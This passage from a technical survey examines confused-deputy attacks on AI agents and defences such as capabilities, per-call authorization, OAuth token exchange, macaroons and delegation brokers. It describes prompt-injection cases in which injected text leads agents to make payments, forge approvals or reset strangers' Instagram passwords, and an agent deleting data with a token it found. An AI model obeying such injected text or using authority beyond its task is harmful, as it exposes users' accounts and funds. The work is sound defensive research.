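*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for permissions like the compiler's, which a program uses without selecting them. The paper compares this to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through, so that no one has to choose which key to use. Unix file permissions work this way, since they depend on the account a program runs under. A coding agent that runs under its user's account therefore has ambient authority over every file the user can open, including files unrelated to its task.

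Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability to STAT. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability to the output file instead of typing its name. The customer has no capability to BILL and so can't pass one, which means the compiler doesn't need to check file names. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority".

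Suppose a user asks an agent to edit a report, and a note in the report tells the agent to edit the payroll file instead. The effect depends on how the agent gets access to files:

| Access by | What the agent presents | Effect of the note |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | A file name | The edit succeeds if the user's account can change the payroll file |
| Token | A file name and a token | The edit succeeds if the token's scope includes the payroll file |
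| Capability | A reference to the report | The edit fails, because a name alone gives no access |

Agents usually carry tokens that are closer to keys than to capabilities in this sense. A program has to choose which token to use, which improves on ambient authority, but it still gets the name of the resource separately. In the PocketOS case, the agent got the token from one place and the volume's identifier from another, and combined them. A token that covers a single file is close to a capability.

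A common objection to capabilities is that their owner can't take them back. Miller and colleagues reply that the owner can hand out a reference to a forwarder, a small intermediary that passes requests on to the resource. Switching off the forwarder ends access for the recipient and for anyone the recipient shared the reference with. This would suit agents that start other agents, because the user could end a whole job's access at once.

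The more serious limit is that a program with several capabilities can still use the wrong one. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable but not impossible. A program that tries each capability until one works is still easy to trick, so it must keep track of what each one is for.

Suppose a user asks an agent to back up old drafts to one folder and then delete them from another, and gives it full control of both. A note among the drafts says to empty the backup folder, which the agent has permission to do. An ordinary program would keep the two folders' purposes separate in its code, but a language model has to infer them from a conversation that now includes the note. The user could avoid this problem by applying least privilege and letting the agent add files to the backup folder but not delete them.

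### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

A second gap in Hardy's remedy is that capabilities prevent some confused-deputy attacks but not all. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved this in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, after giving what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks.

Their definition concerns the places an attacker would like to overwrite. Let $v_r(c)$ be the value that ends up in location $r$ when the attacker runs code $c$ and the deputy then does its work. Let $w_r(c)$ be the value that ends up there when the attacker runs $c$ alone. In simplified notation, the deputy is safe if, for every such $r$ and every $c$,

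$$\bigl[\forall c' : v_r(c') = v_r(c)\bigr] \;\lor\; \bigl[\exists c'' : w_r(c'') = v_r(c)\bigr]$$

Under the first condition, the attacker has no influence on the result. Under the second, the attacker could have produced the same result without the deputy. Tymshare's compiler met neither condition for BILL, because the customer decided what happened to a file they couldn't write to. With capabilities, the customer could not have directed the compiler to BILL.

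Capabilities don't prevent attacks in which the deputy already holds the necessary right and the attacker supplies only the value. Rajani and colleagues give the example of a trusted program that copies a number from a location anyone can write to into a protected one. An attacker who stores 42 in the unprotected location gets 42 into the protected one, even though no capability has reached anyone who shouldn't have it. An attacker may also influence which of two permitted values the deputy writes.

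Agents do this kind of copying constantly. An assistant that maintains supplier records has to enter details from emails. A capability could confine it to one supplier's record, but the assistant could still enter a fraudster's bank account number there. The definition also has to allow for legitimate influence, since a supplier that moves offices should be able to change its address. Rajani and colleagues handle this by letting programmers mark the parts of a deputy that are meant to act on outside input.

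They also proved that capabilities are sufficient if trusted code never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to change. They acknowledge that this restriction makes a programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. They instead propose tracking where each value came from and keeping values that an attacker has influenced out of protected places.

Surapani and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that the confused deputy "cannot arise" under a strict capability system. Miller and colleagues claimed only that capabilities eliminate the common type of attack, in which someone names a resource they have no right to use.

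### Android apps that lent out their permissions

Smartphones provided an early example of programs bypassing a user's consent by calling each other. In 2011, Android asked users to approve an app's permissions when they installed it. An app without a permission could still send a message to an app that had it, and the second app might perform the action for the first. Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Permission Re-Delegation*, found that 320 of 872 apps (37%) were at risk of this because they had significant permissions and accepted messages from other apps without requiring those apps to have a permission.

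Because an app at risk isn't necessarily exploitable, Felt and colleagues searched for actual faults in the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2. They built working attacks from 15 faults in five of these apps, and all the attacks ran in the background with no visible sign to the user. Their search tool was likely to miss some faults, so the true number may have been higher.

The phone's Settings app had one of the faults. When a user pressed certain buttons, Settings sent itself a message to turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS location tracking on or off. It did not check who had sent these messages, so an app that the user had never allowed to control those functions could control them through Settings. Google's Android team confirmed and fixed several of the faults.

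Felt and colleagues argued that the operating system had to solve the problem, because app developers had little reason to. A careless developer's own app isn't harmed when another app misuses it. Their solution, inter-process communication (IPC) Inspection, reduces an app's permissions when it receives a message from a less privileged app. If a game without permission to control GPS sends a message to Settings, Settings can't change GPS on the game's behalf. This resembles the intersection rule for subagents, except that here the less privileged program makes the request and the more privileged one receives it.

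IPC Inspection stopped all the attacks Felt and colleagues had found, but the researchers expected that some apps would have to request more permissions to keep working. Users would then have more to approve, and some apps would hold permissions they needed only when calling other apps.

The method is hard to apply to AI agents. Android can identify which app sent a message and what the user has allowed that app to do, but an email or a web page has no permissions. If an agent kept only the permissions held by everything it had read, it could not act after opening its first web page.

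### An invoice summary that ends in a payment

Surapani and colleagues use a hypothetical example to trace how a confused deputy can arise in a chain of agents. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, a task that requires only reading.

| Step | What happens | The read-only limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user authorises the orchestrator to summarise invoices | In force |
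| 2 | The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text | In force, since reading is allowed |
| 3 | The text asks for something more, such as a payment | In force, though the orchestrator now has a request the user never made |
| 4 | The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent and leaves out the limit | Lost |
| 5 | A payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment | Absent |
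| 6 | The payment service recognises the caller but can't tell that an email prompted the request | Absent |

The handoff in step 4 loses both the limit and the origin of the request. The finance subagent may need its credential for legitimate payments, so checking the credential alone would not reveal the problem. An approval prompt at step 5 might show only an ordinary payment to a plausible supplier.

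If the orchestrator had passed on a read-only credential, and the subagent could use no other, the payment would have failed whatever the agents said to each other. Refusals by individual agents are less dependable. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes systems that carried out harmful actions even after a subagent had refused. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026), a compromised reviewing agent forged its approvals, and unsafe actions went ahead every time unless an independent policy check came before execution.

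Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two records, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where information came from. An email inbox belongs in both, because the user authorizes the agent to read it and anyone can send text to it. Either record alone can look normal, since the first shows a finance agent using its own credential and the second shows an agent reading an invoice. It takes both records to show that a stranger's text led to a payment.

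Agents are also harder to protect than Tymshare's compiler was. The customer gave the compiler a file name, through an input that a programmer could identify beforehand. An agent can take instructions from any text it reads, and the same text may mislead it on one run but not the next.

### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

In the invoice example, the tool runs because the agent called it correctly. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether widely used software for building agents performs any further check. The paper distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools an agent can use, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a particular call, with its specific values, is allowed. (A "capability" here is a tool, not one of Hardy's unforgeable references.) For example, an agent may properly have a refund tool, but that doesn't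 settle whether it may refund $900 to an account that nobody recognises.

Checking the format of a call doesn't prevent this misuse of authority either. A stranger's account number has the same format as a supplier's, so software that checks only the format leaves the choice of payee to the model.

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three packages: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three control which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a fixed rule and refuses calls that break it.

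| Package | Controls it provides | What it doesn't check by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Looks the tool up by name and usually validates the format of its inputs | Whether the values are authorised |
| LlamaIndex | Confirms that a tool with that name exists | Whether the values are authorised |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of permitted actions, plus the scope of the Stripe key | Whether this amount, customer or redirect address is authorised |

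Developers can add human approval to LangChain and LlamaIndex, as LangChain itself does in its coding agent. The audit did not cover the software on Stripe's servers, which may make further checks. Mellafe Zuvic describes the findings as design choices that leave authorization to the developer, not as security vulnerabilities. Those choices are reasonable for a general toolkit, since the toolkit's makers can't know which accounts a shop pays. But a developer who sees a list of permitted actions may assume it offers more protection than it does.

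To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a simulated shop with a tool that changes which account receives the shop's earnings. The test used a fixed tool call in place of a compromised model's output, and the call replaced the shop's account with an attacker's. LangChain's default code ran the call and changed the account, as did LlamaIndex in a companion test. ScopeGate, a program Mellafe Zuvic wrote to check calls before they run, blocked the same call because the new account was not on the shop's list.

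ScopeGate contains no language model. Suppose a call names tool $t$ with inputs $x$, an amount $m$ and a key $i$ that lets the service recognise a repeated request. ScopeGate's decision is roughly

$$\text{allow} \iff t \in P \;\land\; \bigl(\forall k \in K_t : x_k \in A_{t,k}\bigr) \;\land\; 0 \le m \le M_t \;\land\; i \text{ is present}$$

ScopeGate requires that the tool appear in the policy $P$, that each restricted input $k$ have a value from its approved set $A_{t,k}$, and that the amount not exceed the ceiling $M_t$. It checks the amount only for tools that move money, and the key only for tools where a repeated call could do damage. It refuses the call if any condition fails or an error occurs during the check.

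The people who run the system must write the policy without any contribution from a model. ScopeGate compares the account that the agent proposes with a list of approved accounts. Injected text can change the proposed account but not the list. If a model wrote the list, the same text could corrupt both. For this reason, the agent can't be used to collect approved account numbers from old emails, although that would be convenient.

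ScopeGate allowed none of the unauthorised calls in the tests. The first set contained 48 altered or malformed calls, and had shown that an earlier version accepted a special value meaning "not a number" as a payment amount. Mellafe Zuvic then had the model GLM-5.2 try to get calls past ScopeGate over 40 rounds, telling it why each call was refused. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. In another test, a payment agent running Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, proposed an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused each one. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

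The zeros in these results are weaker evidence than they appear. A list that contains only the shop's account will always exclude an attacker's account, so the main demonstration could hardly have failed. Mellafe Zuvic designed both the program and the tests, and acknowledges that a different attacker or a longer attempt might succeed. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show how often ScopeGate would wrongly refuse one. Even if it refused a quarter of such calls, it would have about a 6% chance of allowing ten in a row.

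Fixed lists cause the most trouble when something legitimate changes. If the shop switches banks, a person has to verify the new account and update the list, and a fraudster can try to deceive that person instead. ScopeGate would also allow a refund below the ceiling to an approved customer, even if an injected message had prompted it and the shop owed that customer nothing. Rajani and colleagues identified this gap. The ceiling still limits how much the shop can lose from each mistake.

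A better model would make fewer unauthorised calls, but the system would still need a check. In a related benchmark of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. The benchmark uses one author's attack scenarios, and some flagship models did badly. Companies have good reason to use cheaper models for high-volume work such as customer support, where agents constantly read messages from strangers.

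### The Instagram account takeovers

Meta's customer support assistant for Instagram became a confused deputy on a large scale in 2026. In March, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords and do other account maintenance. It therefore had authority over the accounts of people who weren't part of the conversation.

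Krebs on Security (2026) reported that, at the end of May, hackers persuaded the assistant to send password-reset messages to email addresses that did not belong to the accounts' owners. The hackers took over accounts including those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, and briefly defaced those two with pro-Iranian images.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of June 5 to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that the system did not check whether the address supplied by the person asking for a reset matched the one on the account. Meta attributes this to a bug in a separate part of the code and says that the AI tool itself "functioned as intended". Krebs on Security, relying on a video from the hackers, describes a slightly different sequence in which the assistant first linked the new address to the account. In both versions, Meta's system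 used its own authority to carry out a stranger's request.

Meta has a point about the bug, because a model can't reliably judge from a conversation whether somebody owns an account, and ordinary software should make that check. But this also means that Meta let the assistant start password resets when the software behind it did not make the check. A researcher quoted by Krebs on Security noted that human support staff fall for similar tricks. The missing check would have left them exposed too, though they might have become suspicious of a sudden run of such requests.

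The number of victims is uncertain. Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to April 17, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on May 31. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its figure for that state an upper bound, because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. The total is probably an upper bound too.

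Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) quoted a Meta spokesman as saying on June 1 that the company had resolved the issue, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that takeovers continued for a day after Meta declared it solved. Meta said it had switched the tool off, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required the owners of affected accounts to authenticate again. It promised to fix the email check before bringing the tool back.

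Accounts stayed safe if they had two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. According to Meta, a stranger could still receive a reset link for such an account but could not log in with the new password. The second check worked because the assistant could not waive it.

A simpler fix is available for services where the user is already logged in. The security company Quarkslab built a demonstration medical assistant whose tool could retrieve any patient's record if the model supplied that patient's number. In the corrected version, the tool checks the number against the identity of the logged-in user. Better still, the tool can take the number from the login session, so the model doesn't supply it. The session then both identifies the record and authorizes access to it, much as Hardy proposed.

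People locked out of Instagram have no login session to check. Meta could apply the same idea by sending the reset link only to the email address already on the account, without asking the user for an address. Someone who has also lost access to that email account would need another way to prove their identity.

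## Carrying a user's authority through a chain of agents

A read-only credential would have stopped the payment in the invoice example, whatever the agents told each other, but only if the read-only limit had reached the last agent in the chain. A harness can pass limits to the subagents it starts. Agents that run on separate machines or belong to different companies depend on the credentials they send each other to pass on those limits.

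### One token for every agent

The simplest method is to give every agent a copy of the same bearer token. Suppose a user's token permits reading, editing and paying a company's invoices. If an orchestrator passes it to a subagent that only needs to read one invoice, the subagent can now pay all of them. The invoice service receives the same token from both agents, so it can't tell which one is calling. To cut off the subagent, the user has to revoke the token for every agent.

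According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, each agent in a chain usually either reuses the original token, which gives it too much authority, or has no token, which leaves its actions untracked. For payments, the article suggests a cleaner arrangement in which a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money. Only the banking agent has authority to move money, and it only needs to confirm that the request came from an authorised bookkeeper.

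This keeps the powerful credential in one place, but the banking agent can still become a confused deputy if a forged invoice misleads the bookkeeping agent. The banking agent could refuse the payment only if it could check what the payer authorised, so the request has to include that information.

### OAuth Token Exchange

In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued a standard for passing a user's authority from one program to another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another that suits the next step. The program sends a request to an authorization server, which issues tokens. The request contains a subject token, which represents the user, and may contain an actor token, which represents the agent that will act. It can also name the service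 where the agent will use the new token and the permissions requested.

The new token can represent impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, it identifies only the user, so the receiving service can't detect that an agent is involved. Impersonation works with services that weren't designed for agents, but their logs may show that a user paid an invoice they never saw. Under delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent acting for them.

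A delegation token can also record a whole chain, by nesting one actor inside another. If an orchestrator passes a reading task to a subagent, the subagent's token might contain these claims (statements that the authorization server has signed):

| Claim | Value | May the invoice service use it to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | The user | Yes |
| Scope (`scope`) | Read invoices | Yes |
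| Audience (`aud`) | The invoice service | Yes |
| Current actor (`act`) | The reading subagent | Yes |
| Earlier actor (an `act` inside the first) | The orchestrator | No |

Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and forbid services from considering them in access decisions. If a company discovers that an attacker controls its orchestrator, an invoice service that follows the standard still can't refuse a request on the grounds that the orchestrator was an earlier actor. Services don't have to judge every agent further up the chain, but the authorization server has to stop a bad delegation before it issues the token. It can check a `may_act` claim in the user's token, which names a party allowed to act for the user.

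The authorization server can make the new token narrower than the old one, but the standard doesn't require it to. Agents can even ask for more than they need by accident, because a request that lists several permissions and several services covers every combination:

$$\text{rights requested} = \text{scopes} \times \text{services}$$

If an agent needs to read at an archive and pay at a bank, and puts both in one request, it requests permission to read and pay at both. Jones and colleagues advise programs to limit how many services they name in each request. They also warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the program making the request, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

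### Macaroons

Token exchange involves the authorization server at every handoff. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposes a token whose authority any holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Narrowing authority as it passes from one party to the next is called attenuation. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and every request must satisfy all of them. A holder can add caveats but can't remove any.

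This works because of how the service and later holders compute the macaroon's signature. They use HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The service starts with a secret key $K$ and an identifier $id$ for the macaroon, and each caveat $c_i$ adds one step:

$$\sigma_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad \sigma_i = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i)$$

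The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last signature. That signature is the key for computing the next one, so any holder can add a caveat.

Suppose the invoice service gives the user's software a macaroon with full access. The software gives the orchestrator read access to all invoices, and the orchestrator gives a subagent read access to one.

| Holder | Caveats | Signature | Permitted actions |
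|---|---|---|---|
| User's software | None | $\sigma_0$ | Read, edit or pay any invoice |
| Orchestrator | `operation = read` | $\sigma_1 = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_0, c_1)$ | Read any invoice |
| Reading subagent | `operation = read`, `invoice = 1042` | $\sigma_2 = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_1, c_2)$ | Read invoice 1042 |

When the subagent sends a request, the service uses $K$ to recompute the chain and compares the result with $\sigma_2$. It then checks both caveats. If the subagent tries to pay the invoice because of text in it, the first caveat blocks the request. If the subagent deletes the second caveat, it needs the signature $\sigma_1$, which it never received and can't derive from $\sigma_2$. Adding a caveat for a different invoice doesn't help either, because no request can satisfy both.

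The subagent can therefore do only what every previous holder allowed. This is the safest inheritance rule for subagents, and here the invoice service enforces it, so it holds even if the agents run in different harnesses.

A macaroon limits what a holder can pass on, but an orchestrator that adds no caveat gives the subagent all of its own authority. Adding caveats also requires judgment about what the task needs, and the agents in Xu and colleagues' experiment restricted their subagents too much. A caveat on one service also doesn't control what happens to the data afterwards, so a subagent with read access to invoice 1042 can still send the invoice's contents elsewhere if another tool allows it.

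Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because anyone with the key that checks the signature could also forge a macaroon. Birgisson and colleagues outline a version with public keys that avoids this limitation. A plain macaroon also lists restrictions without identifying who added them, so it is a poorer record of a delegation chain than nested actor claims.

### Binding a token to its holder and to one service

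Macaroons are still bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen one within its caveats. To prevent this, an authorization server can bind a token to a private key that only the intended holder has. With mutual TLS, the holder proves possession of the key when it opens an encrypted connection. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the holder signs a proof for each request. The receiving service refuses the token if the proof is missing or comes from a different key.

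The agent that deleted PocketOS's data used a token it found in an unrelated file. Holder binding would have made that token useless without the matching key, so it might have stopped the agent unless somebody had stored the key where the agent could read it too. But an attacker who hijacks the intended holder doesn't need to steal the token or key, because that agent can already prove it holds the key.

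A token can also specify the one service that should accept it, called the token's audience. Without this limit, if an agent sends the same token to a calendar service and an invoice service, a dishonest calendar service could use it to read the invoices. MCP's current authorization rules require each token to specify a particular server.

### Dantuluri and Sundi's test of agent frameworks

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ask in *Delegation Without Trust* whether such protections would hold if an attacker controlled everything an agent's model wrote. They consider four threats. Their framework results cover three toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorization specification.

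| Threat | What goes wrong | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | An agent uses legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Token theft | An attacker uses a stolen token from somewhere else | Vulnerable | Partly protected |
| Privilege escalation | Injected text leads an agent to gain or use permissions its task doesn't need | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
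| Compromised subagent | A hijacked subagent has authority far beyond its task | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

They then derive eight requirements. By default, the three toolkits meet none of them, and MCP fully meets one.

| Requirement | Meaning | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Every agent's authority leads back to a person's grant | Partial |
| Attenuation | Each handoff can only narrow authority | Absent |
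| Holder binding | A stolen token is useless to a thief | Partial |
| Short lifetimes | Tokens expire soon after issue | Provided |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial |
| Revocation | Cancelled authority promptly stops working everywhere | Partial |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its delegation chain | Absent |
| Enforcement outside the model | Ordinary infrastructure makes the access decision | Partial |

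The evidence is firmest for LangGraph. It is the only toolkit Dantuluri and Sundi ran, though with a scripted agent in place of a model, and Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit also found no default check on the values in each call. For the rest, Dantuluri and Sundi inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read MCP's specification. Their reading of MCP is not entirely consistent, since a second table lists rotation and revocation as outside its scope. None of the three toolkits claims to be an authorization system, so the results show what developers have to add rather than defects in them.

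Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and combines most of the methods above:

1. Each agent proves its identity with a cryptographic credential.
2. The user's login becomes the root of a token that describes what the user has granted.
3. At each handoff, the broker issues a new short-lived token, narrowed to the subtask and bound to the agent that receives it. Only that agent can ask to delegate it further.
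4. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and its restrictions without consulting a model, and logs the chain.
5. When someone revokes a token, the tokens derived from it stop working too.

In tests, the broker blocked all four threats, while a comparison system with one shared token and no outside checks blocked none. Dantuluri and Sundi then generated 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. A compromised subagent could perform all 8,100 actions every time with the shared token, but a mean of 1.5 with the broker.

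Both numbers follow from the setup, since the synthetic environment contained 8,100 actions and each subtask contained 1.5 on average. Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on the point that a subagent's reach under the broker doesn't grow as a company adds more systems. That is an advantage, but it requires somebody to define each subtask narrowly, which no model had to do in these tests.

The broker, like Hardy's capabilities, blocks a confused deputy only when the attacker's request exceeds the delegated authority. If a token lets an agent pay invoice 1042 but doesn't restrict who gets paid, injected text can still redirect the payment.

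The broker resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. The forgeries were random or altered tokens, so their rejection shows little more than that the signature check works. One further attack succeeded, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected, because the broker accepts a victim's token from an attacker who can also present the victim's identity.

Such checks add too little delay to justify leaving them out. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, whereas a call to a language model takes at least hundreds of milliseconds. Running the broker and managing agents' identities would burden a company more than the delay would.

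Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, so nobody else can rerun the tests, although the code is about 160 lines long and something similar would not be hard to write. They have not yet connected the broker to any of the toolkits or tested it with a live model.

A broker of this kind suits a company that controls every agent in the chain. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes systems controlled by one organisation from those that several organisations share under agreed rules, and from open environments that nobody governs centrally. When a chain extends to another company's agents, the first company's broker can't force them to send their tool calls through it.

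### Authentication on public MCP servers

Many MCP servers in use fall well short of the specification that Dantuluri and Sundi assessed. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible servers, and confirmed that 7,973 were live by contacting each one.

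| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About 70% of the servers therefore had no standard way for users to log in and grant an agent limited access. The 40.55% without authentication pose less risk than that figure suggests, because most of those that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses.

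Zhou and colleagues then examined 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. In the usual OAuth login, the user approves access on a consent page. The authorization server then sends a one-time code to the agent's software, which trades it for a token. In 114 cases, the server let anyone register new software without checking where the code would go, and in 72, the consent page did not show the user that destination. A user could therefore approve a connection that looks familiar and give a stranger access to the account, just as a user can approve a command without knowing what it does when the approval prompt hides its effect.

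The 119 servers are not a representative sample. Zhou and colleagues chose only servers that let software register automatically, and excluded 316 because strict company access controls made them untestable. The excluded servers may well be better protected. Finding a flaw in every server is also less unusual than it seems, since an earlier study they cite found at least one unaddressed threat at 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers.

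Of the 119 servers, 81 pass the user's authority on to another service. A server for the note-taking service Notion, for example, accepts one token from the agent and uses a second to call Notion. In 18 cases, Zhou and colleagues found a flaw in how the server connected the two steps. Some of these servers required extra proof that the software finishing a login had also started it, but omitted this protection when they logged in to the second service.

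Zhou and colleagues partly blame how quickly MCP changed. The protocol had no authentication requirement when it launched in November 2024. It adopted OAuth in March 2025 and that June began requiring each token to be issued for a specific server. Many developers may therefore have built only what they needed to make a connection work.

### Revocation during a task

A user may want to withdraw authority after agents have started work. Suppose an orchestrator obtains a one-hour token for a subagent at 10:00, and the user cancels the job at 10:05. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one depends on the implementation. Unless the authorization server revokes both, the subagent can keep working until 11:00.

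When a supervisor finishes or crashes, its subagents' tokens may not be revoked. A subagent that is still running then keeps its token but has no supervisor to report to. The problem is worse if the subagent also has a refresh token, which lets it obtain new tokens by itself. Authorization servers don't normally issue refresh tokens when exchanging one temporary token for another, but the standard allows it for work that continues when the user is absent, as in a headless run.

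Birgisson and colleagues list four general ways to revoke authority, each with its own cost:

| Method | Effect on an abandoned subagent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | It loses access when the token expires | Long jobs must keep renewing |
| Proof of freshness | It must show recent evidence, such as that the user is still logged in | Work stops if the service that supplies the proof fails |
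| A central record of revoked tokens | The receiving service looks up the token and refuses it | Every service has to check the record |
| Credentials split into parts | It can't act if someone withholds one part | There are more credentials to manage |

A short token lifetime helps only if renewal depends on the job still being active. If the authorization server renews tokens automatically, an agent with one-minute tokens can keep its access for as long as an agent with a permanent token.

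Macaroons can enforce this with a third-party caveat, which requires proof from a separate service. The user's software could give a macaroon a caveat that requires proof from a job-tracking service, with each proof valid for one minute. Every macaroon derived from that one would inherit the caveat. When the user cancels the job, the service stops issuing proofs, and all the agents lose access within a minute, including subagents the user never knew about. Miller and colleagues' forwarder has a similar effect, but all requests have to pass through it.

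*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes automatic revocation. If monitoring detects suspicious behaviour or an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system would cancel active tokens throughout the chain. This would be faster than waiting for a person to notice, but a false alarm about one agent could stop legitimate work by many others. Revocation also doesn't undo what agents have already done. If a job is stopped halfway through a batch of payments, someone has to find out which suppliers have been paid.

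### Standards for delegation between agents

Standards bodies have many proposals for agent delegation but no agreed standard. By June 1, 2026, the IETF's OAuth working group had counted 32 drafts about agents and delegation in six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation, according to IETF minutes from that day. Participants discussed whether to combine those seven or whether it was "way too early". The group was also about to revise its charter, which sets out what it works on.

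The proposals differ in how much they would add to existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a draft with authors from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, applies existing standards instead of defining new protocols. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) argues that token exchange lacks common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors, and proposes six ways to do both. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would give the actor claim a consistent form across several types of token. The *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) tries to combine delegation over several hops with company policies and evidence of the user's consent.

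These are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which the IETF doesn't endorse. The working group's own drafts, listed in *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, have more standing. They include a Token Status List from April 2026, which would give services a common way to check whether a token is still valid. That would help with revocation, but not with narrowing authority along a chain of agents or recording the chain.

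According to Zhou and colleagues, the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in across websites, has identified agent-to-agent delegation and scope narrowing as unresolved problems. Developers can already narrow a token at each handoff by using token exchange or macaroons. But without common rules, a service at one company can't verify a delegation chain that began at another.

### Responsibility in long chains

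Even with better tokens, it would still be unclear who is responsible when a long chain goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. If a user's assistant delegates to an agent that delegates to several more, the user can't reasonably be expected to check the agents at the end of the chain. Each agent may also carry out a request that looks acceptable by itself without checking whether it still serves the user's purpose.

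Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to pass on only the access that the subtask needs. They suggest a token based on macaroons, which could permit reading one folder in an online storage service and nothing else. They would also limit which permissions an agent may grant. If an agent is competent to make payments but not to judge which other agents to trust with them, an outside checker would have to approve the handoff.

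Tomašev and colleagues criticise MCP for offering all-or-nothing access to tools with no built-in way to narrow it. This is slightly too strong, since a server that uses OAuth can define narrower scopes. But MCP doesn't require an agent to narrow its authority when it delegates, and Dantuluri and Sundi found the same gap in the later July 2026 version. Tomašev and colleagues also object that A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, lets an agent mark a task as complete but has no standard way to attach proof.

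To assign responsibility, they propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user to renew its authority. In O'Reilly's payment example, the bookkeeping agent might have to choose before it contacts the banking agent. In practice, the company that runs the agent would have to accept the liability, because software has no money to pay for mistakes. Companies would presumably do so only for tasks whose losses they could estimate and insure.

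The alternative, asking a person, brings back the approval prompt and its problems. To limit approval fatigue, Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They also warn against putting a person in the chain merely to take the blame for decisions they can't control. They have not built or tested their proposed framework, and much of it assumes markets in which agents have reputations and post deposits. An overnight run that reached a firebreak would still have to wait until somebody was available to answer.

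## Checking tool calls outside the model

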